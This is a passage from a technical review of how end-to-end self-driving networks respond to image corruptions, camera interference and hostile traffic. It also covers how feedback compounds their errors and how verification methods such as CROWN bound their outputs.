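Boloor and colleagues' painted lines were less precise than either attack, and a human driver could easily see and ignore them. An earlier version of that work, *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, He and colleagues, 2019), examined which parts of the image activated the network most strongly. The network seemed to respond to the lines partly as if they were a barrier that had often appeared on left turns, and it steered sharply left on a right-hand bend. This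 fits the feature explanation of sensitivity, since the network had learned a cue that usually predicts the correct steering and responded to it in the wrong place.

Ordinary corruptions gave less consistent results. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained DAVE-2 separately in two simulators and tested it on ten roads with each type of corruption at five strengths. A drive failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. Without corruption, the car completed every drive in both simulators.

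| Corruption | Drives completed, Udacity simulator | Drives completed, Donkey Car simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 30% | 96% |
| Fog | 54% | 90% |
| Changed contrast | 90% | 52% |
| Random (Gaussian) noise | 86% | 98% |

The same network design was therefore fragile to snow in one simulator and to contrast in the other. The trained weights, the roads' appearance and the simulated car all differed, so the cause is unclear from this experiment. Even so, a list of "most dangerous corruptions" from one simulator may not apply elsewhere.

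Completing the drive was also a lenient test, because a car could weave and still pass. In the Udacity simulator, the measure of weaving in successful drives averaged 44.8% with random noise, compared with 2.8% in clear conditions. Some of the failures, though, may not have been the network's fault. Shifting the image sideways reduced the completion rate to 20% in that simulator, but a sideways shift imitates a car in a different position, which requires different steering.

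### Interference with the cameras of larger agents

Sahu and colleagues tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two much more capable driving agents, in CARLA. Both combine cameras with LiDAR and output points for the car to follow, which other software converts into steering, throttle and brake commands. Interfuser also outputs a map of nearby objects and information about traffic rules, and has a safety controller that restricts the car's actions.

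The team simulated three kinds of camera interference and left every other sensor untouched. The first was the blur that sound waves can cause by disturbing an image stabiliser. The second was a faint pattern designed to make object detectors report objects that do not exist. The third was coloured strips that imitated electromagnetic interference. The simulation ran at 20 frames a second, and the team altered every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh.

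CARLA's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 36. Blur had the most consistent effect.

| Blurred frames | Transfuser: driving score | Transfuser: collisions | Interfuser: driving score | Interfuser: collisions |
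|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 74.2 | 0 |
| Every eleventh | 36 | 2 | 70 | 0 |
| Every fourth | 18 | 3 | 26.1 | 1 |
| All | 0.13 | 11 | 1.5 | 2 |

A test that measured only cross-track error would have missed some of these failures. With every fourth frame blurred, Transfuser averaged 0.13 metres from the lane centre, closer than the 0.23 metres of its clear run, but it had three collisions. The penalty matches two collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian.

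Both agents crashed even though the LiDAR was working normally throughout, evidently because each had learned to rely too heavily on its cameras.

The other two kinds of interference gave erratic results. Transfuser scored 1.1 when the false-object pattern appeared in every fourth frame, but 23.4 when a pattern of the same strength appeared in every frame. Three of Interfuser's runs with coloured strips scored 100, compared with 74 without interference, when the car drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

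Sahu and colleagues report one result per setting, all on the same 1,130-metre route in heavy traffic, and acknowledge that the simulator has some randomness. Running a single red light lowers a perfect score by 30 points. The decline with more frequent blur is believable because both agents show it at every step, but smaller differences may be due to chance.

### A detector for altered frames

The same work proposes a detector, also called AD², that runs alongside the driving agent without access to its internal values. This small network takes images from three cameras at two successive moments and labels the later frame as clean or as affected by one of the three kinds of interference. Overlapping camera views should agree and successive frames should look alike, so interference that breaks either pattern is detectable in principle.

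Sahu and colleagues trained the detector on 11,210 samples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It labelled all the test samples correctly. CyberDet, an earlier detector with about 20 times as many weights, labelled 98.1% correctly.

The test contained only the kinds of interference used in training, so the perfect score is limited reassurance. The team also tried a method that learns only from clean images. It partly separated blurred images from clean ones but failed to separate the other two kinds, so new types of interference could be much harder to detect. The team did not test the detector against an attacker who knows about it and tries to avoid it.

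False alarms could also be a problem in practice. The detector raised none on 1,780 clean test samples, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, or two false alarms a minute at 20 frames a second. The detector has not yet prevented any of the simulated crashes, because Sahu and colleagues leave the car's response to an alarm for future work. They suggest a backup controller that brings the car to a safe stop.

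### Noise inside UniAD and VAD

UniAD and VAD pass information through several internal modules, so researchers can disturb each one separately. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, did this to train more robust networks. In simplified form, their disturbed network is

path = f₃(f₂(f₁(x, δ₁), δ₂), δ₃)

where x is the camera input and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are perception, prediction and planning. The noise δ₁ enters at perception, δ₂ at prediction and δ₃ at planning. In UniAD, noise can enter at each of the five modules.

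The team chose the noise to maximise the sum of all the modules' training errors, so it is the worst case for the network as a whole but not necessarily for the planned path. A perturbation might ruin the map of lane lines but barely change the path if the planner makes little use of that part of the map.

Noise inside the network is also hard to relate to conditions on the road. Fog or a painted line can change δ₁, but only someone with access to the car's software could choose δ₂ and δ₃ freely. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat an attacker without this access, who can only alter images, as a separate case. Sahu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume full access to the network. Engineers can still use internal noise to find the module whose errors do the most damage to the path, as long as they measure the path itself.

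### Hostile traffic

Some tests described as adversarial change the traffic instead of the image. In *Driving in Corner Case*, Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) first had UniAD and VAD drive through real traffic scenes in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. They then reran each scene with a vehicle on a new path, chosen from 32 plausible candidates to make an early collision more likely.

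UniAD completed 87% of the scenes with normal traffic and 40% with hostile traffic. VAD completed 81% and 41%. Both networks stayed on the drivable part of the road about as well in hostile traffic as in normal traffic, so the extra failures were mostly collisions.

The correct response to a vehicle that cuts in is to brake or swerve, so a cut-in is not a perturbation. A failure can even mean that the network responded too little, as in one example where VAD made no attempt to avoid the other car. Some of the collisions may also have been unavoidable for any driver.

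A generative model produced the camera images, which further complicates the results. UniAD's object detection score was 37.9 on real images and 18.5 on generated ones, so both networks were already driving with impaired perception in normal traffic. The drop in performance from normal to hostile traffic is more informative than performance in either condition alone, but it may overstate the effect of hostile traffic if the generated images made the hostile vehicle harder to detect.

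### Vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models can output a written explanation along with the path. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested one of them, Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion weights. It plans 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds and adds a short reason, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking. The study applied eight corruptions to 1,996 recorded scenes. For four of these corruptions, the table shows the average distance between the planned path and the recorded car's path.

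| Change to the images | Average error | Paths that moved by more than 5 m | Explanations that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Mild noise | 2.01 m | 18.8% | 18.1% |
| Darkening | 2.06 m | 51.7% | 39.0% |
| Dense fog | 2.09 m | 47.3% | 33.8% |
| Strongest noise | 2.30 m | 70.6% | 52.7% |

The model is robust when judged by average error, since even the strongest noise adds only 30 centimetres, but it is very sensitive when judged by how far the noise moves its path. Both results can hold because a path can move a long way and still be as far from the recorded one as before, for example on its other side.

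The 5-metre threshold corresponds to a typical shift of only about 0.63 metres per point (5/√64), because Priyadershi and Frtunikj define the movement as a single norm that combines the shifts of all 64 points on the path. A sideways shift of that size is nearly enough to take the simulated car of Ghalan and colleagues out of its lane, but a shift along the road only means that the car plans to go slightly faster or slower. The 70.6% figure therefore measures sensitivity rather than the share of paths that are dangerous.

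Part of the path's movement may also arise because the model chooses among likely words partly at random. The researchers fixed the random seed, so each comparison is repeatable, but a slight change in the image can still change which word is chosen and alter the rest of the output. The natural baseline would be how far the path moves on an unaltered image when only the seed changes.

When a corruption changed the explanation, the path moved by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. By the same conversion, these are typical shifts of about 2.7 and 0.5 metres per point. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using changes in the explanation as a warning sign. However, their test compared explanations for a clear and a corrupted image of the same scene, and a car in fog has no clear image to compare against. It could compare successive explanations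 instead, but those also change for good reasons, such as a traffic light turning red.

Text is another input to these models that can go wrong. Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe RoboDriveVLM, a benchmark that applied six sensor corruptions and five changes to the text prompt. In its tests, driving models were fragile to attacks on the prompt. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) compares several camera-only models in closed-loop simulation. It warns that a physical attack can distort both such a model's visual input and its understanding of the scene, leading to unsafe driving.

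### Whether joint training helps

Supporters of joint training argue that it reduces errors passed between modules. Zhang and colleagues list the weaknesses of separately trained modules as lost information, accumulating errors and mismatched features. For example, a planner developed with perfect distances will use a wrong distance as if it were correct. A planner trained together with the perception module receives that module's usual mistakes as input and can learn to allow for them. But it learns only from mistakes that occur in the training data, and blur or a painted line may cause kinds of error that the data doesn't include.

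Critics argue that joint training removes the places where other software could catch an error. Wu and colleagues consider a single network that maps images to steering "particularly vulnerable" to attack. Sahu and colleagues note that many existing detectors need object boxes or confidence scores, which an end-to-end agent may not provide. In a modular car, a simple rule can reject a vehicle that appears to jump ten metres between frames, but such a rule cannot work on internal values that nobody knows how to interpret.

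Joint training can still allow such checks. UniAD trains its modules together but produces tracks and maps that other software could inspect, and Interfuser has its safety controller. Averaged over the 18 runs with interference, Interfuser scored 57, down from 74, while Transfuser scored 35, down from 100. Sahu and colleagues credit the safety controller for Interfuser's smaller drop. The evidence for this is suggestive at best, because the two agents differ in other ways and all the runs used one route.

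Interfuser scored only 1.5 when every frame was blurred, despite its safety controller. This is probably because the controller depends on the network's own map of nearby objects, so it cannot react to a car missing from that map. Alpamayo R1's explanations have a similar limitation because they come from the same images and network as its path.

The evidence for checks is somewhat better than the evidence for or against joint training. Transfuser and Interfuser are both end-to-end agents, so comparing them cannot show how joint training affects sensitivity. Measuring that effect would require training the same modules both separately and jointly, then exposing both versions to the same perturbations.

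## What feedback does to a network's errors

In a moving car, each of the network's mistakes affects its next input. This feedback can shrink or enlarge the error, and which of these happens depends on more than the error's size.

### A small loop

Suppose a perception module estimates the car's sideways offset y from the lane centre, and at each time step a controller moves the car back by a fraction k of the estimate ŷ:

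y(t+1) = y(t) − k·ŷ(t)

Suppose also that the estimate is ŷ = (1+s)y + b. The bias b is the same everywhere in the lane, while the slope error s produces a mistake that grows with the offset. Substituting the estimate into the loop gives

y(t+1) = (1 − k(1+s))·y(t) − kb

A bias b shifts the position where the car settles to −b/(1+s), but it does not make the car unstable. With k = 0.5, no slope error (s = 0) and a bias of 0.35 metres, the car settles 0.35 metres from the centre, which is within the 0.668 metres of room in the simulated lane of Ghalan and colleagues.

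A slope error can be worse because it can stop the car from converging. Each step multiplies the car's distance from its resting point by 1 − k(1+s), so the car converges only if k(1+s) lies between 0 and 2. With k at 0.5 and s at 3.5, the factor is −1.25. A car that starts 0.1 metres to the left of its resting point is 0.125 metres to the right one step later, then 0.156 metres to the left, and it runs out of room on the ninth step.

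At the starting offset of 0.1 metres, this slope error makes the estimate wrong by 0.35 metres, the same amount as the bias did. How the error varies with position therefore matters as well as its size. A test on recorded driving could even rank the two networks in the wrong order. If the human driver stayed within 5 centimetres of the centre, the network with the slope error would be wrong by at most 0.175 metres, half the error of the biased network, which holds its lane.

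The size of the error still limits the car's swings. With k at 0.5, if the total error never exceeds some value B, the car cannot settle into swings larger than B, however steeply the error changes with position. An error that changes steeply with position but stays small makes the car weave. The car in the example leaves the lane because its error keeps growing as it moves away from the centre.

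A network can also respond too weakly. With s at −0.9, it reports only a tenth of the true offset. The car still converges, slowly, but it settles at an offset ten times the bias, so a bias of 7 centimetres is enough to take the car out of its lane. Making a network less sensitive to everything would therefore be a poor way to make the car safer.

The loop leaves out the car's heading and any delay between image and steering, both of which make overshooting more likely.

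### How fast a steady error uses up the lane

For a real steering angle, Ghalan and colleagues derive the effect of a steady error from the simplest model of a turning car. A car moving at speed v, with its front wheels turned by a small angle δ, changes its heading at a rate of vδ/L, where L is the distance between its axles. If the wheels are off by a constant angle Δδ, the heading is wrong by vΔδt/L after t seconds. The car then moves sideways at v times the heading error, or v²Δδt/L. Adding up this sideways movement over T seconds gives

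y = v²T²Δδ/(2L)

with the angle in radians. With v at 8.94 metres per second, L at 3.005 metres and T at 1.85 seconds, this gives the limit of 0.84 degrees mentioned earlier. By the end of that time, the car is pointing 4.6 degrees off the lane direction, which is small enough for the approximations to hold.

The limit is inversely proportional to the squares of the speed and the duration, so tripling the speed cuts it to a ninth. Halfway through the 1.85 seconds, the car has used only a quarter of its room, so an early correction helps much more than a late one.

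Because the formula contains no feedback, the choice of T has to account for all of the network's ability to recover. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T to the steering bias at which their simulated car began to leave the lane on the highway, then used the same value on the arterial road. Their highway verdicts stayed the same when they varied T across a 1.7-fold range. Because T is squared, the tolerated error varies almost threefold over that range. The 0.84 degrees they later use as a limit in verifying networks is therefore a working figure rather than a physical constant.

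A network that keeps correcting its steering can tolerate more error. If it steers back by 2 degrees for every metre the car is off centre, without overshooting, then with a steady error of 0.84 degrees the car stays 0.42 metres from the centre.

### Compounding errors in imitation

Many steering networks learn to imitate an expert from images and commands recorded while the expert drives. A small mistake can take the car somewhere the expert never went, where the network has no training images and is more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) that the bound on how much worse the network does than the expert over a whole task grows with the square of the task's length.

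Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Suppose a drive consists of H decisions, and each moment of driving has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the probability that the network chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert meets. The network's expected total cost is then at most

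expert's cost + H²ε

The bound grows with the square of H, the number of decisions in a drive, because the first mistake can happen at any decision and can spoil all the later ones. For a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second, H is 600. If ε, the chance of a mistake at each decision along the expert's route, is one in 10,000, the network has about a 6% chance of making any mistake on that route, but the bound allows an expected 36 units of extra cost. If each mistake spoiled only one decision, the expected extra cost would be 0.06.

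The theorem assumes nothing about whether the car can recover, and in some artificial problems the cost does grow this fast. The theorem gives no useful limit once ε exceeds 1/H, because the total cost can never be more than H.

A tighter bound holds when mistakes are recoverable, meaning that the expert could take over after any single wrong action and keep the extra cost below u. Drifting a little within a wide lane is recoverable in this sense, but hitting a parked car is not. When mistakes are recoverable, the extra cost is at most uHε, where ε is now the network's error rate in the situations that the network itself reaches. A low error rate on the expert's route does not guarantee that this rate is also low. With u at 20, or two seconds of bad driving, the bound falls from 36 to 1.2.

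Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) to reduce the error rate in those other situations:

1. Record the expert driving and train a network on the recording.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the correct action in each of them, and add these examples to all the earlier data.
4. Train a new network on the enlarged dataset, and repeat from step 2.

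They prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to H, at least one of the networks makes few errors in the situations it reaches itself. "Few" means close to the error of the best single network on the combined data from every round, so the guarantee is weak if no network of the chosen design can fit that data. The proof also assumes that the training error has one bowl-shaped minimum, which is true for the linear controller in their steering experiment but generally not for a deep network.

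In that experiment, the controller steered a video-game kart on a track floating in space, and the kart fell off if it strayed too far. More data did not improve ordinary imitation, because the expert's laps were much alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15. The controller only computed a weighted sum of the colour values in a 25-by-19-pixel image, so compounding errors do not require a deep network.

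Ghalan and colleagues used DAgger for the steering networks they tested in simulation. When the car drifted out of its lane, a conventional path-following program supplied the correct steering. The program had the lane's position, so it could label any situation immediately. Doing this on a real road would mean letting the network drive badly in traffic while a person judged how they would have steered.

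### Errors in continuous steering

The quadratic bound counts any difference from the expert as a mistake. This works for a choice between "left" and "right", but a network that outputs a steering angle almost never matches the expert exactly, so its ε is 1 and the bound gives no information. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner with enough examples can get arbitrarily close to a smooth function and still differ from it almost everywhere.

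They then prove that errors can grow exponentially, even in systems that look easy to control. In their setting, the motion is smooth and predictable. The effects of a disturbance die out exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The learner sees n recorded drives of H steps each, but does not know the equations of motion. For a certain family of such problems, a learner can bring its error on the expert's drives down to about some small value εₙ. But any learner that returns a "simple" controller will, on at least one problem in the family, have an expected extra cost of at least

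constant × min{1.05^H · εₙ, 1/(ML²)}

A simple controller here is smooth and has no memory, and any random noise in its output is the same in every state. L is its Lipschitz constant, and M limits how sharply its slope can change. The factor 1.05^H doubles about every 14 steps and reaches roughly 130 after 100 steps (ten seconds at ten decisions a second), but the second term caps the growth.

The proof uses two systems, each with an expert that keeps it stable but would destabilise the other. The recorded drives do not show which system the learner is controlling. A controller that did nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Likewise, in the small loop, an estimate with s = 1 brings the car back at once when k is 0.5, but when k is 1.5 each step doubles the offset and reverses its sign.

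The lower limit applies to every training method that uses only recorded drives, but Simchowitz and colleagues show that it does not hold for controllers that are not smooth, that have memory, or whose randomness depends on the state. In their simulation of a hard case, ordinary imitation did worst. A diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually refining random noise, did better, and it improved further when it planned and carried out four or eight actions at a time. Applying no control eventually beat every trained controller, because this system returns to its path on its own.

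With its wheels held straight, a car pointing one degree off the lane direction keeps drifting at a constant rate, so the disturbance neither dies out nor grows exponentially. For systems that may be unstable by themselves, the paper proves that no method that learns only from recorded drives can avoid exponential error growth in the worst case. Ordinary lane keeping falls between such systems and those in which disturbances die out on their own. Engineers also know far more about how a car moves than the theorem assumes the learner knows. The results therefore show that accurate imitation does not guarantee good driving, but they do not show that errors in a typical steering network grow exponentially.

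Two positive results in the paper are more useful for driving. Ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the expert's drives are spread widely enough around the intended path, which supports the common practice of recording recoveries as well as good driving. The other result concerns a controller that keeps the system stable, in the sense that the effect of a disturbance after t steps is at most Cρᵗ, with ρ below 1. Its extra cost is then at most

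C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ)

times the sum of its errors on the expert's drives. With C and L both equal to 1 and ρ at 0.9, this multiplier is 30, however long the drive. Both kinds of instability appear in this formula. A more sensitive controller has a larger L and so a larger multiplier, but it is closed-loop stability that stops the multiplier from growing with time. Here L describes how the steering responds to the car's state, which is a different quantity from the network's response to pixels.

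### Seventy-two perturbations on a real car

*Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) tested directly whether sensitivity on recorded data predicts failure on the road. The team applied 41 perturbations to camera images and 31 to LiDAR point clouds, using a Volkswagen Passat that a computer could drive. The camera images went to a steering network modelled on DAVE-2, and the point clouds went to Autoware Mini, a modular system that groups nearby points into boxes, plans a path around them and follows it. Because Autoware Mini groups the points using geometric rules rather than a neural network, the LiDAR results are evidence about feedback but not about the sensitivity of networks.

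The study had three levels. Offline, the team perturbed a 128-second recording and compared each system's output with its own output on the unaltered data. They then replayed recorded data on the car's computer to check that each perturbation ran fast enough for live use, within 33 milliseconds for a camera image and 200 for a point cloud. This check ruled out 4 camera perturbations, including fog, and 11 LiDAR ones, which left 57 for the driving test. In that test, the team inserted the perturbations into the live sensor data while the car drove itself at 20 kilometres per hour.

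All the driving took place on one public street, 450 metres long, with three curves, parked cars and no lane markings. The camera tests used a shorter stretch with two turns. Camera perturbations had five levels of severity and LiDAR perturbations had three. The team started with the most severe level and tried milder ones only after a failure.

The table shows the results for eight camera perturbations. The offline figures are mean squared changes in the steering-wheel angle, in radians squared.

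| Perturbation | Offline change, average over severities | Offline change, highest at any severity | Drive at top severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | 5.78 | Failed: erratic steering at the start |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | 2.27 | Failed: turned too little |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | 1.88 | Completed |
| Equalised brightness | 0.65 | 1.30 | Completed |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | 0.50 | Failed: turned too much |
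| Pixelation | 0.10 | 0.39 | Failed: turned too much |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | 0.10 | Failed: collision |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 0.25 | Completed |

A high-pass filter keeps edges and fine detail but removes broad areas of light and dark. In offline tests, where the network did not control the car, the filter typically changed the network's steering-wheel angle by about 18 degrees (the square root of 0.10, converted from radians), compared with 51 degrees for raindrops. But when the network drove with the filter at top severity, the car crashed 96% of the way along the route, while raindrops did not stop it.

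Squaring the steering change removes its sign and so hides whether the errors alternate or persist, which may be part of the explanation. In the small loop, with k at 0.5 and no slope error, a bias that reverses at every step moves the car only a third as far as a constant bias of the same size. The published averages don't show whether the errors from raindrops and from the filter differed in this way.

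Camera failures also clustered at five places along the route, including the start, a turn, and a point just after the turn where the car drifted into the path of parked vehicles. An average over a recording gives these places no extra weight. Chance could also explain some of the results, because the filter changed the steering by nearly the same amount at every severity, but the car completed the route at the second-highest severity and collided at the highest.

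Offline results had some predictive value. For individual combinations of perturbation and severity, the rank correlation between offline steering change and failure on the road was 0.56, where 1 means that the two orderings match and 0 means that they are unrelated. None of the five combinations with the largest offline changes was among the top five for failure, but this mismatch is weak evidence because each combination had so few drives that many combinations probably tied for the highest failure rate. The correlation is also hard to interpret, since the team tried milder levels only for perturbations that had already caused a failure.

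The car completed some drives even though the network's steering commands were far from normal. With equalised brightness, the command jumped from frame to frame more than in any other successful camera test. The car's mass and steering probably smoothed out many of these jumps, an effect NVIDIA's engineers had observed with PilotNet.

### LiDAR objects that vanish and return

For LiDAR, the offline test measured the share of the original detections that survived a perturbation. This share predicted failure even less well, with a rank correlation of 0.40. Randomly thinning the point cloud preserved only 74% of detections on average, yet the car completed its route at the highest severity. Adding noise only to the points on detected objects preserved 97%, but the car collided at all three severities.

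During the drives, parked vehicles disappeared from the system's output for a few frames and then returned. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that a brief gap can cause a collision, and that repeated gaps prevent the planner from settling on a path. The recording contained five point clouds a second, so a car travelling at 20 kilometres per hour moves about 1.1 metres between clouds. An object missing from three successive clouds is therefore absent for over three metres of travel. If the planner steers toward the gap, the car is closer to the object when it reappears and has less room to correct.

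The problem does not show in the share of nearby vehicles detected on the road, which stayed at 94% or higher. The team calculated that share only for drives that did not fail.

The study has considerable limits. It covers one car and one street, and the network had trained on the same street, although in a different season. The road tests comprised 119 drives for 57 perturbations, about two for each, so the result for any single perturbation could easily change on a repeat. The perturbations were also digital. The network also failed in real mud, glare and raindrops, in tests the team ran mainly to evaluate retraining on perturbed images. It completed the route with simulated raindrops at full strength but never with real ones, which suggests that the digital versions are an imperfect substitute.

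### How much offline tests reveal

The Munich study compared perturbations applied to one network and measured error against that network's unperturbed output. An earlier study by Codevilla and colleagues compared different networks and measured their error against an expert driver. They trained 45 models in the CARLA simulator, varying the data, design and training method, and saved each at several stages of training. Each saved version then attempted 25 trips in a town and weather absent from its training data. The next table shows how strongly several offline measures correlated with the share of trips completed.

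| Offline measure | Recorded images | Correlation with success |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared steering error | Forward camera | 0.39 |
| Mean squared steering error | Forward camera, with disturbances added to the expert's steering | 0.54 |
| Mean squared steering error | Forward camera and two side cameras | 0.77 |
| Mean absolute steering error | Forward camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Forward camera | 0.65 |

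These figures exclude the half of the models with the worst offline scores. That probably lowers the correlations, because an offline test separates a good model from a terrible one more easily than it separates two good ones.

Changing the images helped more than changing the formula. The side cameras pointed 30 degrees left and right, so their images showed roughly what the car would see if it had turned away from its path. Errors on these images show how the network responds after a mistake, much as measuring the small loop's estimate away from the lane centre would reveal a slope error.

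Codevilla and colleagues found that adding up steering errors over time, weighted by speed, predicted failure no better than the plain absolute error, although the lane-budget formula suggests it should do especially well. A possible reason is that a single large error at a junction can end a trip without much affecting an average over hours of driving. Of the two models mentioned earlier, which had similar prediction errors, one completed most trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

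*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of larger driving networks, notes that offline tests also leave out other road users' reactions and often penalise a valid path because the human driver chose another. *LaWanle* (2026) points out that even the second version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates the consequences of each plan, uses views rendered in advance near the human driver's path. The model's plan therefore never affects the views it receives.

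Offline error seems to predict driving performance better when the test scenes are more varied. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which used difficult and diverse traffic, the model with the largest offline path error also drove worst. But UniAD and VAD did not rank consistently across the offline and driving tests, so the offline scores could not reliably separate these two capable models.

Offline error may be most useful for tracking progress within one design. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), a team at the robotaxi company Waymo found that as it added data and computation to one family of networks, offline error and the rate of failures while driving fell together along a predictable curve. This relationship did not hold between different designs, and it can also fail when only the training changes. *Lao Siji* (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance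 system, to drive in scenes reconstructed from real recordings. Training it for longer on recorded data gave the smallest offline path error among the related versions, but also the largest increase in scenes where the car failed through its own fault.

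## Bounding what a network can output

Road tests and tests on recorded data try a limited number of inputs, so a network can pass them all and still fail on an input that lies between two that were tested. Verification methods calculate limits on the network's output that hold for every input in a stated set. If the limits fall within a chosen tolerance, the network is certified for that set. This certification is a mathematical result and does not mean that a car is approved for the road.

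### A network with two hidden units

A tiny steering network is enough to show how the main methods work and where they lose accuracy. Its input s is the strength of some fog, from 0 (clear) to 1 (full strength), and its output is the resulting change in steering:

f(s) = ReLU(2s) − 2·ReLU(2s − 1)

Between s = 0 and s = 0.5, only the first ReLU is active (its input is positive), and the output rises from 0 to 1. Above 0.5, the second ReLU subtracts twice as fast as the first adds, so the output falls back to 0 at s = 1. Someone who tested only clear weather and full fog would find no change in steering and miss the peak at s = 0.5.

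### Limits on the slope

One way to rule out a hidden peak is to limit how steep the network can be. The example rises with a slope of 2 and falls with a slope of −2, so its Lipschitz constant is 2. Given this constant, the two end tests are enough to bound the output, because an output that is 0 at both ends and never changes faster than 2 cannot exceed 1 in between.

The quickest way to bound the slope is to multiply the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the most it can stretch a change in its input. The first layer turns s into the pair 2s and 2s − 1, so it stretches a change by √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8. The ReLUs add no stretch. The last layer, with weights of 1 and −2, stretches a change by at most √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2. The product is about 6.3, over three times the true value. With that bound, the end tests would show only that the output stays between −3.2 and 3.2.

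The product is too high because it is calculated as if every layer's input lay in the direction that layer amplifies most. This overestimate can grow with each layer. The same calculation gave about 790,000 for AlexNet, the image classifier tested in 2013.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the product as easy to compute but trivial, and propose a tighter method called LipSDP. It uses the fact that a ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more. If the input changes by Δz and the output by Δa, then Δa(Δz − Δa) is never negative. LipSDP gives each ReLU a multiplier and searches for the multipliers that prove the smallest limit on the slope. For the example they are 2 and 4, which give

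(Δf)² + 4Δa₁(2Δs − Δa₁) + 8Δa₂(2Δs − Δa₂) ≤ 16(Δs)²

This inequality holds for any values of Δs, Δa₁ and Δa₂, where Δf = Δa₁ − 2Δa₂. The second and third terms are never negative for real ReLUs, so (Δf)² is at most 16(Δs)² and the slope is at most 4.

That is better than 6.3 but still twice the true value. A slope of 4 would occur if the second ReLU were active and the first were not, which is impossible here because 2s is always larger than 2s − 1. This form of LipSDP considers each ReLU separately, so it cannot exclude that case.

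Fazlyab and colleagues also describe a tighter form that adds a constraint for each pair of ReLUs. They report that its limits almost match the true constant in experiments. The added constraint requires the outputs of two ReLUs to change equally whenever their inputs do, but this fails in the example. When s goes from 0 to 0.5, both inputs rise by 1, while the first ReLU's output rises by 1 and the second's stays at 0. Limits that depend on this constraint are therefore unproven estimates.

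The tighter form also takes a lot of computation, because the number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of hidden units. A network with 100,000 units would need about five billion. Another shortcut is to measure the slope at many random inputs and take the largest value. That works for large networks, but it gives no guarantee, because it can miss a steeper spot.

### Limits on the output itself

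Bound propagation pushes a whole range of inputs through the network one layer at a time, without using the slope. In its simplest form, it keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each unit. When s can be anything from 0 to 1, the first ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1. Combining these extremes bounds the output between 0 − 2 and 2 − 0, or [−2, 2], while the true range is [0, 1].

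These interval bounds are wide because they combine values that never occur together. The lower limit of −2, for example, pairs the first ReLU's value at s = 0 with the second's at s = 1. Splitting the range of s into pieces, bounding each one and taking the overall extremes gives tighter bounds. Two equal pieces give [−1, 2], and each further doubling halves the excess, so four pieces give [−0.5, 1.5] and sixteen give [−0.125, 1.125].

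Splitting the input range takes little computation when only one input varies, such as fog strength, but it is infeasible when pixels vary separately. Halving the range of each of DAVE-2's 39,600 input values would produce 2^39,600 pieces.

CROWN, a more accurate form of bound propagation, tracks how each unit depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. Over the whole range of s, the first ReLU is always on, so its output is exactly 2s. The second ReLU's input runs from −1 to 1, and its output lies between the lines 0 and s. The network's output is therefore at least 2s − 2s = 0 and at most 2s ≤ 2, so CROWN gives [0, 2] without any splitting. If the range of s is split at 0.5, each ReLU is either always on or always off within each piece, so the network is linear there and the limits are exactly [0, 1].

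The α-CROWN refinement adjusts the slope of the lower line to get the best limit. Here the line (2s − 1)/2 also lies below the second ReLU, and using it gives an upper limit of 2s − (2s − 1), which is exactly 1, without splitting. Another refinement, β-CROWN, splits the problem according to whether an undecided ReLU is on or off. This helps when the input has too many dimensions to split directly, although n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases.

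All these bounds can be wider than the true output range but never narrower. A network that fails certification may therefore still be safe, so the failure needs further investigation.

### Four steering networks on two simulated roads

In September 2026, Ghalan and colleagues at Western Michigan University used CROWN to bound how much fog, darkness and low sun could change a network's steering. They trained two networks for a highway and two for an urban arterial road, all in the CARLA simulator. For each road, they trained one network only on clear images and the other on clear images plus images with fog, darkness and low sun. The highway networks had 5,152 and 15,456 ReLUs, and the arterial ones had 50,944 and 101,888.

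Each network learned to imitate a larger one that was similar to PilotNet and had about 107,000 ReLUs. The researchers never verified the larger network. They kept the smaller ones to five layers because adding layers without changing the number of ReLUs made the certified limits 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide.

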